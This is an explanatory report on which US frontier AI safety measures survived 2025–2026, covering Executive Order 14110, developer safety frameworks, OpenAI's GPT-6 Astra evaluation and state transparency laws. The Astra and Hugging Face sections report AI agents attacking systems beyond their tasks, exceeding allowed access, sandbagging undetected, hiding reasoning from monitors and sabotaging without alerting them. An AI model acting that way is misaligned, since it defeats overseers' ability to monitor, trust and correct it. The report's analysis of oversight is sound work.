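# Frontier AI Safety Measures That Survived the Turn to Competitiveness in US Policy

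## The turn to competitiveness and how to tell what survived it

Frontier AI safety measures are laws, government programs and company policies meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The United States put many of its measures in place in 2023 and 2024. Federal policy then turned to competitiveness, with officials treating AI mainly as a matter of national economic and strategic advantage, and above all as a race with China. Some measures ended during this turn. Others were still running in early December 2026, some under new names or with a smaller scope.

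### What stood at the end of 2024

The centerpiece was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it with a signature. Most of Order 14110 assigned work to those agencies, including writing testing guidelines, studying risks, and developing tools the Department of Energy could use to check models for nuclear, chemical and biological hazards.

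Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report to the government on an ongoing basis. The term covered broadly trained models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

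Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold several later laws also use. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in between eleven and twelve days, so the cluster rule let the government identify the machines that could produce a reportable model within weeks.

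The government also had the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had set up in November 2023. The institute's work included pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. This testing depended on the companies' consent. NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include other frontier developers.

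Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that had publicly promised the Biden administration they would welcome outside oversight. Several developers had also published safety frameworks, which name the capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards each level of danger requires.

Two further measures dealt with physical goods. A federal framework covered synthesis screening, which means checking whether orders for custom DNA or RNA, or the customers placing them, pose a danger. The United States also already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries such as China and Russia, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

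### The turn, September 2024 to July 2025

An early sign of the turn came on September 29, 2024, when California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supplied the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee this work. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state. The veto therefore mattered well beyond California. With no federal law in place, the bill would have set a de facto national standard for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

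President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded a batch of other earlier orders. His campaign platform had described Order 14110 as a hindrance to innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). The reporting duty ended that day, but the AI Safety Institute stayed open. The rescission had little effect on much of the rest of the order, because agencies had already written the studies and recommendations it called for. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said at the time that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it.

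Three weeks later, on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance took the new position to the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed. Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) recorded that Vance also said none of this meant that all concerns about safety "go out the window".

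On July 23, 2025, the administration set out its policy in a single document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's focus as American supremacy in the race with China and lists its three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals. The plan assigns tasks to federal agencies and places no duties on developers.

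The opening pages of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, are deregulatory. The White House wrote that Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also told them not to interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. Congress was wary of curbing the states, and in the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

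The plan's innovation pillar later addresses problems that AI safety researchers work on. The White House conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and called for a research program on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. It also asked for federal testing facilities, evaluation guidelines, and meetings at least twice a year on how to evaluate models. It justified these measures on practical military grounds, saying that an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake.

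### The partial swing back in 2026

In 2026 federal policy moved partway back, prompted at first by alarm over the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability. A model that meets the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for 30 days to examine it before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. But by early July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

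In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Such an attack fits the danger that Order 14110 had described as evasion of human control at least as well as it fits criminal hacking. The benchmark in Order 14409, then a month old, measures only cyber capability.

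On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A month later they held majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is weak evidence of demand for safety rules, because an answer about AI and data centers together may reflect fear of dangerous models or anger over nearby construction. By early December the election had not changed any federal law, since the new majorities do not take their seats until January 2027. More than two dozen House members had already joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect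 their own jurisdictions.

### Four tests and four outcomes

After two years of this it is tempting to count survivors by their names. That fails in both directions.

A measure can keep its name but lose much of its substance, so checking only whether it still exists can miss the change. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, kept its title in the Action Plan, but the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The chip controls are a larger example. The existing rules stayed in effect when the Commerce Department dropped a planned Biden-era extension of them in May 2025 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), but in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

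A measure can also survive a change of name. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement still listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the areas the center would evaluate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Officials were also using the language of competitiveness before the turn. When Biden's Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for the reporting duty in September 2024, it argued in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that the defense industry would have to adopt powerful AI models "to remain internationally competitive".

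Four tests give a better reading than the label does.

- Legal force: who has to comply, under what authority, and what follows if they refuse. A statute, an executive order and a company's promise differ greatly here, even where the wording is the same.
- Risks covered: which dangers the measure addresses. The usual candidates are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and a measure can drop one of them without any announcement.
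- Resources: the money, staff and access to models behind the measure. Order 14409, for instance, relies on existing appropriations, which leaves the funding of some of its tasks unclear.
- Effect on developers' conduct: whether a company ran a test, added a safeguard, delayed a release or published a report that it would otherwise have skipped. This is the hardest to establish, because companies seldom explain what they would have done anyway and much of the evidence is confidential.

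A measure counts as kept if its function and name are unchanged, relabeled if only its name has changed, narrowed if it covers fewer risks or carries fewer powers, and lapsed if it is no longer in force. A measure with a new name and a smaller scope counts as narrowed, because the loss of scope matters more than the change of name. Legal force and risks covered mostly decide which outcome applies. The other two tests help show how much that outcome means in practice, since an office can, for example, keep its whole mandate but lose the people who carried it out.

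### The reporting duty of Order 14110

The reporting duty is a clear case to start with, because its end has a date.

The reporting requirement was legally binding while it lasted. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industrial base for national defense. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. Under a proposal BIS issued on September 11 that year, companies would have notified it each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 more to correct an incomplete reply. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven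 quarters before it could stop.

All of this served to carry out Order 14110, which BIS cited as one of its authorities. Trump's rescission of the order removed that basis but did not change the Defense Production Act. Under Commerce's 2024 reading of the act, a president could impose a similar duty again without a vote in Congress.

Companies had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These results covered whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. Companies also had to describe how they protected their training runs and their model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model.

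BIS planned to use an existing survey program. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. With 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each. Critics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had warned that onerous regulation would hold back American firms while China pressed ahead. By the agency's own estimate, the paperwork looks light for what it called "well-resourced technology companies", but the estimate does not account for the burden of sharing trade secrets with the government.

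The reporting duty may have led a company to test more carefully, but no public evidence shows that it did. Neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule gave Commerce the power to hold back a model whose results looked bad. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Developers' answers were confidential, and little is publicly known about how the exchanges worked in practice, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported when the duty ended.

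The reporting duty still counts as lapsed. Order 14409 restored part of its function in June 2026, more than sixteen months later, and goes further in one respect, because the government can examine the model itself, whereas under Order 14110 it read the company's own account. But the new order's benchmark covers only cyber capability and developers may decline to take part, while the earlier report was compulsory and covered several kinds of risk.

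## Developers' safety frameworks

President Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025 but left alone the safety frameworks developers had written for themselves. No federal law requires developers to have a framework. Some states now require large developers to publish one, but the companies still decide most of its contents.

### The Seoul commitments and the five steps

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice spread after May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to define the point at which a model's risks would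 become intolerable and to publish how they would keep risks below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not do so.

The promise was voluntary, and companies had been slow to honor an earlier one. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cited Politico.

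The cyberattack rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) show how a framework works in practice. There are five steps.

1. Name a danger. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability. The harm must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.
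2. Set a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.
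3. Test the model, both during development and before release. A model may perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a test method that overcomes this, or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.
4. Apply the safeguards. At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and protect it against misuse before outsiders get it. It must also guard against the model's own misconduct before using it widely inside the company. At Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.
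5. Decide. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The strictest rule, in the fourth step, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when a halt can end.

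### How the frameworks differ

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and cunning to sabotage the organizations that rely on them, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. None covers cyberattacks. A model that OpenAI would rate Critical for its cyber capabilities could therefore meet none of Anthropic's thresholds, although Anthropic says it addresses some other risks in separate documents.

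OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It puts several other dangers on a lower tier for further research, including models that undermine their own safeguards and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in its April 2025 revision the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI narrowed its framework in that respect, but the same revision gave self-improvement its own category.

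Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks too, and their 2025 editions differed in scope. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI grouped its risks into malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped it. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

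At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who run the business make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when a major part of the decision is a "marginal risk" argument, which is the claim that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

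OpenAI also has a clause on rivals. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* reported that the company reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Even so, a less careful developer's release can lead OpenAI to lower its own standard.

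Both companies keep these frameworks separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents. This separation makes it easier to keep a policy flexible, but a company's most ambitious promises may not be in the text that a regulator would hold it to.

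### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The largest loosening came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy. Until then the company had publicly committed, in the words of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were, whatever its competitors did.

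The new policy splits that commitment in two. One part sets out what Anthropic expects to do whatever other companies do. For instance, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. The other part sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations alone.

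Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but said it looked likely enough to prepare for.

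Capability thresholds were also hard to assess. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but wrote in its log of policy updates that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. The company also came to regard fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid, and it now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe.

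Some promises to delay remain, but they are conditional. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume if it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

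These conditions are demanding. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

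In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress continued at the same pace because other sources of progress were fading. The company argued that there would then be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The first two promises to delay depend on this threshold, as does the duty to have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report.

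Anthropic's policy requires it to delay if it clearly leads or if its rivals are clearly careful. The policy requires no delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which nobody knows how careful the others are. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic did add new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to state its view of the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which it grades itself in public. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This shows that the roadmap gets work started, but not that the company's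 models have become safer.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, anticipated that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair point about the old text, but it also means that the old promise was weaker than many readers thought.

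The harder objection is that any developer can use Anthropic's argument. Each company can cite the others as its reason to continue, and the more companies do so, the more accurate the argument becomes. A promise to pause alone was valuable because keeping it would have required a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it before the situation it feared arose. The change may also have effects beyond Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* pointed out that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

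The Responsible Scaling Policy counts as narrowed because Anthropic's regular risk reports improve transparency but do not replace a commitment to stop. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company under real commercial pressure would have rewritten that commitment anyway, and that the reports give outsiders something they can check.

Later revisions strengthened some provisions and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also made explicit that it could still pause whenever it thought this wise. In July it began requiring that at least 200 employees see the completely unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

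### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in August 2026. On August 6, the company concluded from several days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No OpenAI model had reached that level before.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra only where it did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, with automated systems that read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a response by security staff.

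On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it chained several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

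To release Astra, OpenAI had to show that it could deal with two dangers. The first was that criminals would use the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on cyber defense.

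The second danger was that the model would attack something without being asked to. OpenAI tested for this with traps modeled on the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

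That result is encouraging but not conclusive. On September 9 OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the trap test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It had also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI therefore released a more dangerous model while one of its layers of protection was getting weaker, judging that Astra's better behavior and the other safeguards made up for this.

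OpenAI published the system card on September 3, the day it began the release and less than four weeks after it first said that it could not rule out a Critical rating. In that time, the framework led the company to disclose the danger before release, secure its internal work and restrict access to the model's most dangerous functions. OpenAI itself, not an outside body, judged whether the safeguards were good enough. It also set the requirements and ran most of the published tests.

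### What drove the pauses

By OpenAI's own account, the July attack on Hugging Face prompted much of what the company did afterward that summer, so the framework cannot be credited with all of it.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any task that could run code or reach the internet. It reviewed each task before letting it resume. This was a response to the incident, since nobody had yet rated Astra as possibly Critical.

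The cause of the next pause is less clear. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, the company said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. The incident was probably the main cause. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

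The framework's influence is easiest to see in the restrictions specific to Astra. OpenAI's evaluation results pointed to a threshold that required safeguards during development. Even without the framework, OpenAI would have had strong reasons after the Hugging Face incident to be careful with any model that was good at hacking. It is less obvious that it would have told the public within a day that an unreleased model might be dangerous.

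The incident also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI applied its safeguards. Before July, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on major reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had protected those products better than its own test environment.

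AI Lab Watch, an outside critic, had raised concerns about this area more than a year earlier. In 2025 its *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" than the old one because it took seriously the risk of a model misbehaving inside the company. But the review judged the planned safeguards against such misbehavior inadequate and criticized OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that they worked. Events in 2026 bore out the review's central concern. The review gives no score, so it cannot be used to rank OpenAI against its rivals.

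OpenAI has since committed substantial resources to closing the gap. In August it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. When a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI could cut these resources again without breaking any federal law.

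Incidents continued after Astra's release. OpenAI later suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. TechCrunch connected this pause to a series of security incidents, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade publication InfoCom. In one incident, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it had acted without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

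OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, gave it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Many of those standards were new. Since July, OpenAI had begun to require safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches the public. In August, the company had written that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore seems to result more from rules that OpenAI tightened after the incidents than from the framework it had published in 2025.

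Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, so the delay held up the next generation of models. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents. If so, the delay is evidence that a developer can slow down without an accident forcing it to. The delay does not show that the Responsible Scaling Policy required it, because the 2026 version allows Anthropic to pause for any reason but requires a pause only in the narrow circumstances it lists.

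Both companies are now looking for a way to slow down together. Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level. The proposal would apply the logic of a safety framework to the whole industry and remove the disadvantage that Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

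They also need a common way to measure ability. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

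## State transparency laws for frontier developers

Since federal policy turned to competitiveness, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to do part of what they promised in their safety frameworks. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws, which take much of their wording from SB 53, take effect on January 1, 2027.

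### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 uses training compute and revenue to determine which developers have which duties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Order 14110 also used. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The most demanding duties and all of the act's fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded startup with a model above the compute threshold and little revenue has to report incidents, but California cannot fine it under the act for failing to.

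Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
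- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information already available elsewhere in a similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

This definition covers the main dangers that Order 14110 named, but its part on cyberattacks applies only to models that attack on their own. If a criminal guides a model through an attack step by step, the resulting damage would probably fall outside the definition, because the criminal is supervising the model.

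SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using their models inside the company. The law does not specify where a threshold should lie or how strong a safeguard must be.

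Under SB 53, the developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to explain the change publicly if the promise were part of its SB 53 framework.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to disclose little more than the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the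 unredacted text for five years.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the day the release began, the latest date SB 53 permits. Its publication is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because developers were already publishing system cards before California required them.

A company does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not learn from them about a model that a developer held back, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

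### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines in California

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
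- deception by a model against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm has occurred, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to OES.

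The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter.

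These protections matter more because SB 53 does not set up routine inspections, and much of what a developer promises in its framework concerns work that outsiders never see. But the special protections do not cover most of a developer's staff. An engineer with no safety duties who notices a broken promise has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow the company's own framework, and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

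### How New York's RAISE Act differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The two laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way.

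The wording of the New York and California laws differs in one place. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, whereas California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" the topic. New York's wording could help the state challenge a vague framework.

The most visible difference is that New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

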